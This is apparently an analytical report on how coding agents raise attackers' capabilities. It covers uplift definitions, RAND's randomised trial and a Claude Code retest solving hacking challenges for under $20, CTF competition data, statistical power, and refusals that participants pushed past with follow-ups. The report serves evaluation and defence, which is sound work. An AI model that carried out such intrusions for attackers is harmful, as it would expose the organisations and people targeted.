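# How much coding agents help malware authors: evidence from trials, competitions, exploit prices and attack data

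## What attacker uplift means and how it can be measured

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and acts on the results with little human input. Programmers can describe a task in ordinary English to a commercial agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and get back working software, and attackers can do the same. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or extort the owner of the machine it runs on, and much of the work of making it is ordinary programming, such as reading documentation, writing scripts and working out why something crashed. How much do coding agents help attackers of different ability, and what kind of evidence could we use to find out?

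### Flaws, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. NIST, the US standards agency, includes weak procedures and internal controls in its definition as well as faulty code, but most vulnerability statistics count only software flaws. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. Modern phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so an attacker may need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used together to get past them all.

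A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to deal with the problem. No patch exists, so even careful users are exposed. An n-day is a flaw that is already public, usually with a patch that many users have not installed. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, while an attacker who uses an n-day starts from a published description.

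Malware differs from an exploit, and an attacker can use either without the other. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects official US definitions, includes short scripts and firmware as malicious code alongside full programs, so writing malware can be a small job or a large one.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery), makes them run there (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel for sending orders (command and control), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something (actions on objectives). A malware author works mostly on the tools, the foothold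 and the control channel. Exploits are used mainly in the exploitation stage.

### How intrusions begin

Even for the initial break-in, attackers use valid accounts more often than exploits. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) breaks down the incidents that the security firm's responders investigated in 2025. In 43.9% of them, the intruder came in through a valid account without multi-factor login, which requires a second check, such as a code on a phone, on top of a password. Another 24.6% began with an exploited flaw, 7.0% with a service left exposed to the internet, and 5.3% each with brute-force password guessing, search results rigged to lead to malicious pages, and social engineering (tricking a person).

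These shares come from one firm's cases, 82% of them in North America, and cover only how the intruder first got in. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may later use an exploit to gain higher privileges, so exploits probably played a part in more than 24.6% of the incidents. But measuring attackers' progress by exploit data alone will miss most of the ways they get in.

Counts of exploited flaws leave out some of the effects of malware. Rapid7 describes a busy trade in the output of infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and session cookies from a victim's browser. If a coding agent helped someone write a better infostealer, more intrusions would begin with valid accounts, and the increase would not show up in those counts. Many intruders also don't write their own malware. One rented product, Bunny Loader, accounted for 45.6% of the 2025 incidents in which Rapid7 found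 malware. An improvement to one author's product can therefore reach many customers, although a trial or survey would count that author as one person.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the change in what an attacker achieves with AI, compared with the best they could do without it. The comparison is counterfactual because the same attack can't happen both with and without AI, and the result depends heavily on what other resources the attacker is assumed to have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) sets the baseline at what a determined user could already do with open documents, search engines and commodity software. An agent that repeats a tutorial anybody can find therefore gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. For malware, the baseline arguably has to include the underground market as well, because a novice who cannot write an infostealer can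 still buy one.

Some sources define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions: a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) ties the term to real-world harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. That improvement can be small even when both versions help an attacker a lot.

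The definition matters in practice because developers use uplift in their rules for handling dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor" in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. Such an actor has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. The threshold specifies the attacker's skill and the baseline (publicly available research and tools), but it doesn't quantify "material".

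Vaccaro and colleagues propose a number, a simple ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio U of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means a fivefold gain. If the person could do nothing unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the person can now do something they couldn't before. The ratio can be compared across tasks that are scored differently, but it doesn't show the absolute size of the gain, so readers also need the difference between the aided and unaided results. A rise in success rate from 1% to 5% gives U = 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives U = 2 but adds ten times as many successes per hundred tries.

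### The forms of uplift

An attacker can gain in at least five ways. AI may raise the chance that a try succeeds, cut the hours a try takes, cut its cost in money, increase the number of tries, or enlarge the set of people able to try at all. Rodriguez and colleagues sort the gains under two labels, "capability uplift" for skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks and "throughput uplift" for scale and speed. A finer division comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who build their estimates of yearly harm from four factors. In simplified form:

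expected harm per year = attackers × tries per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The damage term also covers what Murray and colleagues call target uplift, in which the attacker takes on bigger, better-defended victims than before.

Because the factors multiply, modest gains in several of them can add up to a large one. Take an invented attacker who spends 40 hours on each try and succeeds 5% of the time. In 1,000 hours this person makes 25 tries and can expect 1.25 successes. With a coding agent, a try takes 10 hours and succeeds 10% of the time, so the same 1,000 hours hold 100 tries and yield 10 successes. The success rate has doubled, the speed has quadrupled, and output has risen eightfold:

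U = (10% ÷ 5%) × (40 hours ÷ 10 hours) = 2 × 4 = 8

A study that recorded only completions per try would find a doubling, and one that recorded only time would find a factor of four.

The eightfold figure assumes that the attacker's time is the limiting factor. If only 25 targets are worth attacking, the attacker has no use for the extra tries, and the number of successes just doubles.

When agents bring in new attackers, the average number of successes per attacker can rise much less than the total. Suppose there are 100 attackers like the one above, with 1,000 hours each, and agents raise their combined total from 125 successes to 1,000. Suppose agents also allow 400 novices who used to achieve nothing to succeed once each. The total is then 1,400, more than eleven times the old figure, but the average only slightly more than doubles, from 1.25 to 2.8, because the novices lower it.

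The effect of AI help also depends on which step of the attack it improves. Murray and colleagues assume, as a first approximation, that an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. If an attack has three steps with success chances of 90%, 90% and 6%, its overall chance is their product, about 5%. Perfecting both easy steps raises that only to 6%, whereas doubling the hard step's chance to 12% raises it to nearly 10%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that have been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill, and argue that the main danger is that AI will drastically reduce the time, money or skill those stages require. To detect this, they suggest measuring time to completion, success rate, the expertise the user needs, and how easily the task can be repeated against many targets.

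### Skill tiers

What an attacker gains depends on what was holding them back. The evidence on coding agents mostly sorts people into four tiers: novices, technical users, professional criminals, and experts or state teams. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a finer scale that RAND uses, with five grades of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). That scale grades operations, not people, so this table matches its grades to the four tiers only roughly.

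| Tier | Nearest RAND grade | Resources for one operation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Below OC1 | One person without security training | Knowledge |
| Technical user | OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Practice in specialised steps |
| Professional criminal | OC2 to OC3 | From one capable person for weeks with $10,000 to ten professionals for months with $1 million | Skilled labour |
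| Expert or state team | OC4 to OC5 | From 100 people for a year with $10 million to 1,000 people for years with $1 billion | Scarce exploits for well-defended targets |

Novices don't know which tool to use, what an error message means, or what to do next. Until recently, they could not exploit even a publicly known flaw unless a better programmer had prepared the code. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that this barrier had largely gone by April 2026. Claude Code, given prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, solved a set of hacking challenges in under an hour each, including some that people with 2025 chatbots had almost never completed. When the agent does nearly all the work, the novice's uplift is close to the agent's own ability. This is one reason Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test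 AI alone, people alone, and people with AI.

Technical users know the basics, so they have less to gain from explanations than from help with the parts they have never practised. Professional criminals can often buy what they cannot make, such as stolen access or rented malware, so they are more likely to gain by saving labour and reaching more victims per working week. State teams have plenty of people and money but run short of working exploits against hardened products. Exploit brokers, which buy exploits from researchers and resell them mostly to governments, offer millions of dollars for these. RAND warns that such prices overstate what an additional attack costs a state, because a state reuses its exploits and infrastructure.

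Attackers can now make up for some missing skill by spending money on computing. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Letting the models use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular sophistication from the operator.

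### Why direct measurement is hard

Uplift is hard to measure from real attacks, partly because attackers hide. RAND points out that publicly known attacks are a subset of those taking place and that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. When an attack is discovered, investigators may find traces of AI in it, but they cannot watch the same attacker do the same job without AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that the causal effect of AI on the number of attacks is hard to establish, since a recorded rise could also come from better detection. Murray and colleagues built their baseline largely from statistics that predate widespread use of AI by attackers. Those statistics are getting older, and nobody can go back and collect more.

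A randomised trial supplies the missing counterfactual by giving AI to some participants and withholding it from others. But the participants are volunteers, and the tasks have to be safe stand-ins for crimes, so researchers need separate evidence that the tasks resemble real crimes. People in the control group may also secretly use AI. Results go out of date quickly too. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) finished their trial for UK AISI in January 2026 and published it in late May as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. By then, the stronger agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested were already on public sale.

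Methodologists disagree about whether it is worse to overlook a dangerous model or to raise a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking one is worse, so they accept the usual 5% significance level and ask for studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. A small trial could fail the stricter test even though its data are compatible with a large uplift, so a finding of "no significant uplift" should be read alongside the range of effects it doesn't rule out.

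Researchers therefore use several measures, each of which captures a different part of the problem. Controlled trials compare people with and without AI on the same tasks. Hacking competitions rank agents against human teams. Many are capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players break into prepared systems to retrieve hidden strings. Market prices for exploits and malware should fall if agents make them easier to produce and demand stays the same. Bug bounties, which software makers pay to people who report flaws in their products, put a dollar value on what an agent finds. Time-to-exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure (or patch) and its first known use in an attack. Analysts often estimate it from lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. Records of misuse, gathered by AI developers and security firms, show what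 some attackers have tried to do with models. Benchmarks produce either a capability score, which is the share of offensive test tasks a model completes, or a harm score, which rates how far the model complies with harmful requests and how usable its output is. Risk models combine numbers from such sources with expert judgement where data are missing to estimate damage.

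## Controlled trials with human attackers

A randomised controlled trial assigns AI access by chance, so the two groups should be alike on average in skill, patience, past practice and anything else that affects hacking, including things nobody measured. The control group's results therefore show roughly how the AI group would have done without AI. UK AISI gives this reason for randomising a workplace study of its own. The groups come from the same population and only one gets AI, so researchers can attribute later differences to AI.

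Other comparisons lack random assignment. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on players in a live hacking contest who could consult an AI assistant. Players with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI expertise reached competitive scores, while players with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI expertise solved few challenges. Skill with AI may partly make up for missing hacking skill, but players with more AI expertise may also have been better programmers or more motivated.

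Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model in 2024 with a before-and-after trial. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes 62 employee volunteers, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 technical staff who were not. They worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the search engine and the model. Comparing each person's two hours removes differences between people, but by the second hour the volunteers had practised and may also have been tired, and the design can't separate either effect from the model's. Giving half of the volunteers the model first would balance out practice and fatigue, although anyone who learned a technique from the model could still use it in the hour without it.

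Randomised trials also have weaknesses. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. A developer may update the model partway through a trial, so that early and late participants receive different treatments. So many everyday tools now include AI that it is also hard to keep a control group from using it, and when control participants do use it, the trial underestimates uplift. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the treatment group, a true uplift of 20 percentage points would be measured as 16.

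### The RAND trial

The main randomised evidence on attackers below expert level comes from RAND's trial for UK AISI. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI access. They sorted participants into novices and technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They were arranged in three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete operation. The trial is indirect evidence about malware authors, because it tested the skills needed to break into systems and move around in them more than the ability to write a finished malicious program.

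The AI group had access to leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, which answered questions and suggested steps that the participants carried out themselves.

Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI access raised the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Across the tiers and chains, the estimates were generally not statistically significant, meaning differences of that size could fairly easily arise by chance even if AI had no effect.

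Aguirre and colleagues cautiously suggest that the larger figure for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more and so narrows their gap with stronger ones. But in a team contest covered in SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained most and less skilled ones did worse.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical users 1.4 times faster, though again the differences weren't significant. These ratios are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed, so the finishers being compared may differ in ability even though the original groups were randomised. Suppose that, without AI, only the best novice in a group finishes, in four hours. In an identical group with AI, the best novice finishes in two hours, and a weaker one, who would otherwise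 have failed, finishes in five. The average time falls only from 4 hours to 3.5, even though the best novice is twice as fast and one more person succeeds.

Novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than simply improving their execution of every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes something similar in a case study of a novice who entered hacking contests with an agent framework. The framework lowered the initial barrier by providing overview, structure and guidance. A case study can't show how common that is, but it suggests a mechanism. Beginners often fail because they don't know what kind of problem they are looking at, and a chatbot can tell them.

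Help with the first steps of a chain adds little to the chance of finishing it when the hard steps come later, which fits the trial's early gains and few completions. Over a longer period, this help could matter more, because people who would otherwise have given up in the first hour may go on to learn the rest. RAND therefore advises AI developers to focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

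Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. So a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people, lost a noticeable amount of time to safeguards.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

We can work out roughly what a trial of this size is able to detect. The uncertainty in the difference between two completion rates depends on the rates (p) and the number of people in each group (n):

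standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 157 participants, there are about 78 in each group. The standard error is largest if around half of each group finishes, when it is √(0.25/78 + 0.25/78), or 8.0 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of repeated trials would exceed it). For the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, it must be about 3.6 standard errors.

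The table applies this to the whole trial and to a single skill tier, assuming half of the participants were in each tier. It also includes a trial with 110 participants, the median size of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | With a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole RAND trial | 78 | 22 points | 29 points |
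| One skill tier | 39 | 32 points | 41 points |
| Median uplift study | 55 | 27 points | 34 points |

So RAND's trial was larger than most, and it could still easily have missed an uplift that would worry anyone responsible for security. If 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, an observed gain of 18 points would carry a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The data would be compatible with anything from a slight handicap to a 40-point gain. And if the true uplift were exactly 18 points, a trial like that would find it significant only about 37% of the time. (If few people finish without AI the picture improves somewhat. With an unaided completion rate of 10%, the detectable difference for one tier falls from 32 points to about 25.)

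The evidence for skill-levelling is weaker still, because it comes from comparing two gains that are each uncertain. Novices gained 13 points more than technical users, but with 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points.

Larger trials would settle some of this, but they would need hundreds or thousands of participants. Detecting an 18-point uplift among novices takes about 240 novices for 80% reliability and about 400 for 95%. Detecting the 5-point uplift seen among technical users would take more than 3,000 of them. Only three of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' sample had over 1,000 participants of any kind. Some pilots don't aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that its sample was too small for that, and treats its observations of how people use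 the model as a result.

### When almost nobody finishes

The harder chains have a different problem, called a floor effect. If almost nobody in either group completes an attack chain, the difference in completion rates will be close to zero even if AI has taught people a great deal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of about the same size, had the same problem, with 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completing the whole workflow.

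Since none of the 78 people with AI completed a chain, we can still be fairly confident (at the 95% level) that the true completion rate for such people, with those models and that much time, is below about 4%. RAND's result is therefore evidence against the idea that 2025 chatbots turned large numbers of ordinary people into capable attackers within a working day.

When almost nobody succeeds, a trial can miss a small rise from a very low base. If nobody succeeds without AI, at least six of the 78 people with AI would have to succeed for the usual exact test to give a significant result. That would happen about 80% of the time if the true success rate with AI is 10%, but only about 20% of the time if it is 5%. Yet a 5% success rate may matter a lot outside the laboratory, since it would mean 500 new attackers among 10,000 people who want to attack someone and currently can't.

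Researchers can avoid the floor effect by scoring partial progress, as RAND did when it looked at gains question by question. Partial scores change more easily, so a trial needs fewer people to detect a difference. But they are a weaker guide to harm, because an attacker who completes only the first half of a chain may have stolen nothing. Partial progress is most useful as a warning that attackers could complete the whole chain if the remaining steps get easier.

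### The retest with a coding agent

The remaining steps did get easier. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The prompts contained no security knowledge, and the researchers intervened minimally, to work around processes that had hung. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the trial's participants had eight hours. Using the models cost less than $20 for the whole set. On RAND's own scale, the weakest grade of attacker has up to $1,000 for an operation, enough to pay for the full set at least 50 times.

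RAND's retest compared an agent in 2026 with people in 2025. It was not a second trial, because RAND did not recruit new participants or randomise anyone. At least three things had changed since 2025: the models were newer, they worked as agents instead of chatbots, and RAND's researchers had taken the place of the participants. We can't tell from the retest how much each change contributed.

There is some reason to think the move from chatbots to agents mattered a lot. With a chatbot, the participant reads a suggestion, types it in, works out whether it worked, and decides what to report back. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps and may not notice. In a reflection on the biology trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such trials measure a model's abilities combined with people's skill at drawing them out. In that trial, 40% of participants never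 uploaded an image for the model to look at. An agent takes over much of the user's part by running commands, reading error messages and trying again by itself.

The harness, the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working towards a goal, matters for agents too. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test on a live network in which only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished the job, until a cheap harness closed the gap between it and other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that assessments should cover the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. By that standard, the RAND trial used a weak configuration, even though its models were strong.

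How much does the lack of randomisation matter? For the claim that an agent on public sale can carry out these attacks, hardly at all. Almost no one had completed the harder chains before, so chance differences between groups could not explain the result. For the claim that novices can now do so, it matters more. A rough way to put it is:

novices' success rate = share who can set up and direct the agent × agent's success rate

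If, to use invented numbers, 60% of novices could get the agent running and it then succeeded nine times in ten, 54% of them would complete a chain that almost none could complete before. The actual success rate is unknown, because solving each challenge once doesn't establish one. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical users may find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect that barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can talk people through it. I think they are probably right about the direction of the effect, but the share of novices who would benefit is less certain. At least one real intruder seems to fit their description, a beginner whose prompts to Claude and Codex led to breaches at 14 companies, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

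Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. They worry that attackers' agents could do the same on real systems whose owners have only partly patched them or cleaned up after a break-in. Unless evaluators restore the target between runs, they will underestimate how much time and money a later model needs.

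### Results that age before publication

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, and the retest overtook it four weeks later. The pace of improvement makes this hard to avoid. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports estimates by UK AISI of the "time horizon" of leading models, which is the length of the security tasks they can complete, measured by how long human experts need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months (for tasks that models complete 80% of the time), and newer models have since run ahead of that trend. The newest chatbots in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, nine months before publication. At 4.7 months per doubling, the time horizon grows almost fourfold over such a gap:

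2^(9 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.8

METR's reflection, by someone who helped run the biology trial, describes a similar delay there. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was under way. The reflection proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers can repeat for every release. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so including another model once the participants are in place adds little to it. Even with two trials a year, the time horizon would more than double between them if AISI's estimate held.

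A trial's measurements of what people can do without AI stay useful, because that ability changes slowly and is expensive to measure. The retest was informative only because RAND already knew that people had struggled with the same challenges. Future researchers could reuse that baseline if the challenges stay secret enough that newer models haven't seen the answers in training.

A trial measures how well people use AI for a task today. But a decision about whether to release a model, particularly one whose release can't be undone, depends on how well people would use it after it has been out for a few years and everyone has had practice. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate these two questions.

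### Targets, volunteers and safeguards

The targets in RAND's challenges were passive, with flaws to exploit but nobody watching for intruders or trying to remove them. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests are close to saturation and call for environments with active defenders, although these cost more and the results depend on the defenders' skill. Making passive targets harder has helped only for a while. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models broke into a better-secured simulated network that had no deliberately planted route in.

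Using passive targets could bias measured uplift in either direction. An agent that tries many things in quick succession makes noise, which doesn't matter in a CTF but might give a novice away within minutes on a monitored network. If so, the trial overstates uplift. But speed matters more when someone is trying to stop the attack, and a trial with passive targets misses that benefit. An attacker who needs one hour instead of eight may be gone before the defenders respond. Tests of offence alone also leave out defenders' use of AI.

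Trial participants also differ from real attackers. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered for the 2024 study, 97 were eligible, 85 got a session and 62 completed both hours. People who volunteer and finish are probably more curious about hacking than average, but they stop when the session ends, whereas a criminal with a financial motive may spend weeks on a problem. If AI helps beginners mainly by keeping them from giving up, a trial that ends after eight hours will miss some of the benefit.

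A trial with ordinary commercial models measures what the public product offers, including its refusals. That suits a judgment of the product as sold, but it underestimates the help available to someone who has a similar model without safeguards. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards in its December test to measure the underlying ability. To find out what safeguards achieve, researchers would need to assign some participants at random to a version without them, under close supervision. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not show this, because people who get further into an attack probably ask more alarming questions and so meet more refusals.

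Newer human studies leave most of these gaps open. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists a study by Basque and colleagues in which people used a language model for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts and exploit writers depend on this skill. But the study's default model was GPT-4o, older than most of the chatbots in RAND's trial. A more useful trial now would randomly assign novices to use an agent, a chatbot or neither to attack a network that someone is defending.

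Professional criminals and state teams are harder to study this way. METR notes in its reflection that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new than when it is to follow an established procedure. The most skilled participants in RAND's trial were technical users. Meta's 31 experts were closer to the upper tiers, but they worked for only two hours, used a 2024 model and were not randomly assigned.

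## Hacking competitions

Skilled hackers are hard to recruit for trials, but thousands of them enter competitions every year for prizes and reputation. Most of these competitions are capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), and since 2025 many entrants have used AI agents. Competition records cover far more people than any trial, including some of the best hackers in the world. But teams aren't randomly assigned to use AI, so a difference between teams with and without it may have other causes.

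### How a CTF works

In the usual format, called Jeopardy, every team gets the same list of challenges. Each comes with a short description and something to work on, such as a program, an encrypted message, a recording of network traffic or a deliberately vulnerable website. Typical categories are cryptography, web exploitation, reverse engineering and forensics, which here means recovering evidence from damaged or disguised files. A team that solves a challenge finds the flag and submits it to the contest server, which checks it immediately.

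Harder challenges earn more points. At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest described in Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), the hardest are worth up to ten times as much as the easiest. If teams tie on points, the fastest usually wins. Contests also differ in difficulty, from picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students, to the DEF CON contest for experts. Depending on the contest, solving 90% of the challenges can therefore be anything from a beginner's result to a world-class one.

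Some contests use an attack-and-defence format instead. Each team runs its own copy of the same vulnerable service (Debono 2026, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). Teams earn points by stealing flags from each other's copies and by keeping their own running while they fix its flaws.

CTF records are useful for measuring agents because all teams face the same tasks and the server logs who solved each one and when. No judge has to decide whether an answer is good enough. With hundreds of teams competing, researchers can also rank an agent among people, which is easier to interpret than a percentage score.

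### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran the NeuroGrid contest for 72 hours in November 2025. It set 36 challenges in nine domains. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 were human-only and 120 used AI agents. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

Press coverage drew opposite lessons from the results. SecurityBrief led with gains for experienced teams, reporting that AI multiplied output by up to 4.1 among elite teams and 1.4 overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* put the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams. The original report, Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, contains both results, and its methodology note shows that they measure different things:

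solve-rate ratio = share of AI teams that solved a challenge ÷ share of human teams that solved it, averaged over all challenges

speed ratio = median solve time of human teams ÷ median solve time of AI teams, counting only teams that solved the challenge

| Measure | All teams | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve-rate ratio | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.69 |
| Speed ratio | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Comparing only the best teams can lower the solve-rate ratio while raising the speed ratio. In an invented example, five of 100 human teams solve a challenge, with a median time of 6 hours, and 16 of 100 AI teams solve it, with a median of 4.3 hours. Over all teams, the solve-rate ratio is 3.2 and the speed ratio is 1.4. If we compare only the best five teams on each side, all of them have solved the challenge, so the solve-rate ratio falls to 1. The five fastest AI teams have a median of 1.5 hours, so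 the speed ratio rises to 4. The overall speed ratio is lower because AI also let weaker teams solve the challenge, and they took longer.

The press release that Hack The Box (2026) issued with the findings used the word "output" for the speed ratio, and much of the coverage repeated it. The word is misleading because a team that works 4.1 times as fast produces 4.1 times as much only if it never runs out of challenges it can solve. At NeuroGrid, the best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box also doesn't specify when the clock for each challenge starts. If it starts when the contest opens, a team running ten agents in parallel will look fast on every challenge, even if each agent works at a human pace.

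Whether AI teams were faster overall depends on the type of average. Help Net Security reported that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams, but by the report's medians they were 43% faster. Both can be true if some agents spent a very long time on a challenge, since that raises a mean but hardly changes a median.

The 3.2 also mixes two effects. Hack The Box gives another comparison, for teams that completed at least one challenge, in which AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%. (Some coverage attributes these figures to "top" teams. They can't describe the top 5%, because that would be six AI teams, and the fifth-placed one captured 38 of the 45 flags.) Combining them with the shares of teams that solved anything gives the ratio for all active teams:

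(73% × 27%) ÷ (46% × 16%) ≈ 2.7

So AI teams were more likely to solve at least one challenge, and those that did solved more than the human teams that did. The remaining gap between 2.7 and 3.2 probably comes from averaging the ratios challenge by challenge, which gives a hard challenge that hardly any human team solved as much weight as an easy one. More than half of the human teams that attempted a challenge solved none. Some of them presumably quit after looking at one or two, whereas an agent keeps working unless its owner stops it.

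Neither ratio measures how much AI helps people of a given skill. Hack The Box labels the 3.2 ratio its "early career" result, but that figure covers all teams, including elite ones. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their performance in NeuroGrid itself, so a beginner with an excellent agent would count as elite, and an expert whose agent got stuck might not. If the percentiles come from a single ranking of human and AI teams, teams in the same band necessarily have similar scores, and the solve-rate gap has to shrink towards the top. To compare skill tiers, we would need to know how good the teams were before they used AI.

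The solve-rate ratio also has a ceiling. If human teams in a group already solve 60% of the challenges, AI can't raise the ratio above 1.67, even if the absolute gain is large. The shrinking ratio is therefore weak evidence that experts gain less from AI.

The label "AI-augmented" also covers very different arrangements. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entrant who came fifth among the AI teams without solving any challenge by hand. The entrant's job was to launch the agents, notice when they stopped and prompt them to try something else. Such results mostly show what an agent can do, and give little evidence of how a skilled hacker benefits from one.

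Coding and reverse engineering are the domains most relevant to malware authors. Hack The Box reports solve-rate ratios of 2.09 and 2.17 for these domains and calls them "near-parity" at the elite tier, although they amount to a twofold difference.

### People as the bottleneck

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026), cited earlier for its findings on players' expertise, looks more closely at what the human contributes. It followed 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, which had no published solutions. The players could consult Claude models through a chat assistant, and the researchers gave the same models to four autonomous agents.

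The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points in about four hours of running time, at a cost of about $95. That score would have placed it second among the human teams. Claude Code, which anyone could buy, scored 4,600 with the same model and would have come third. The players had access to these models too, so the model's ability cannot explain why most teams did worse.

The chat logs suggest that things went wrong because players mostly just relayed commands and results between the model and the computer, which slowed the work. Players had told the researchers beforehand that they would work with the assistant step by step, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. They usually ran the suggested commands at once, reported the result after a median of 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Weaker teams often asked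 repeatedly for a complete solution, which worked only 13% of the time. Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little.

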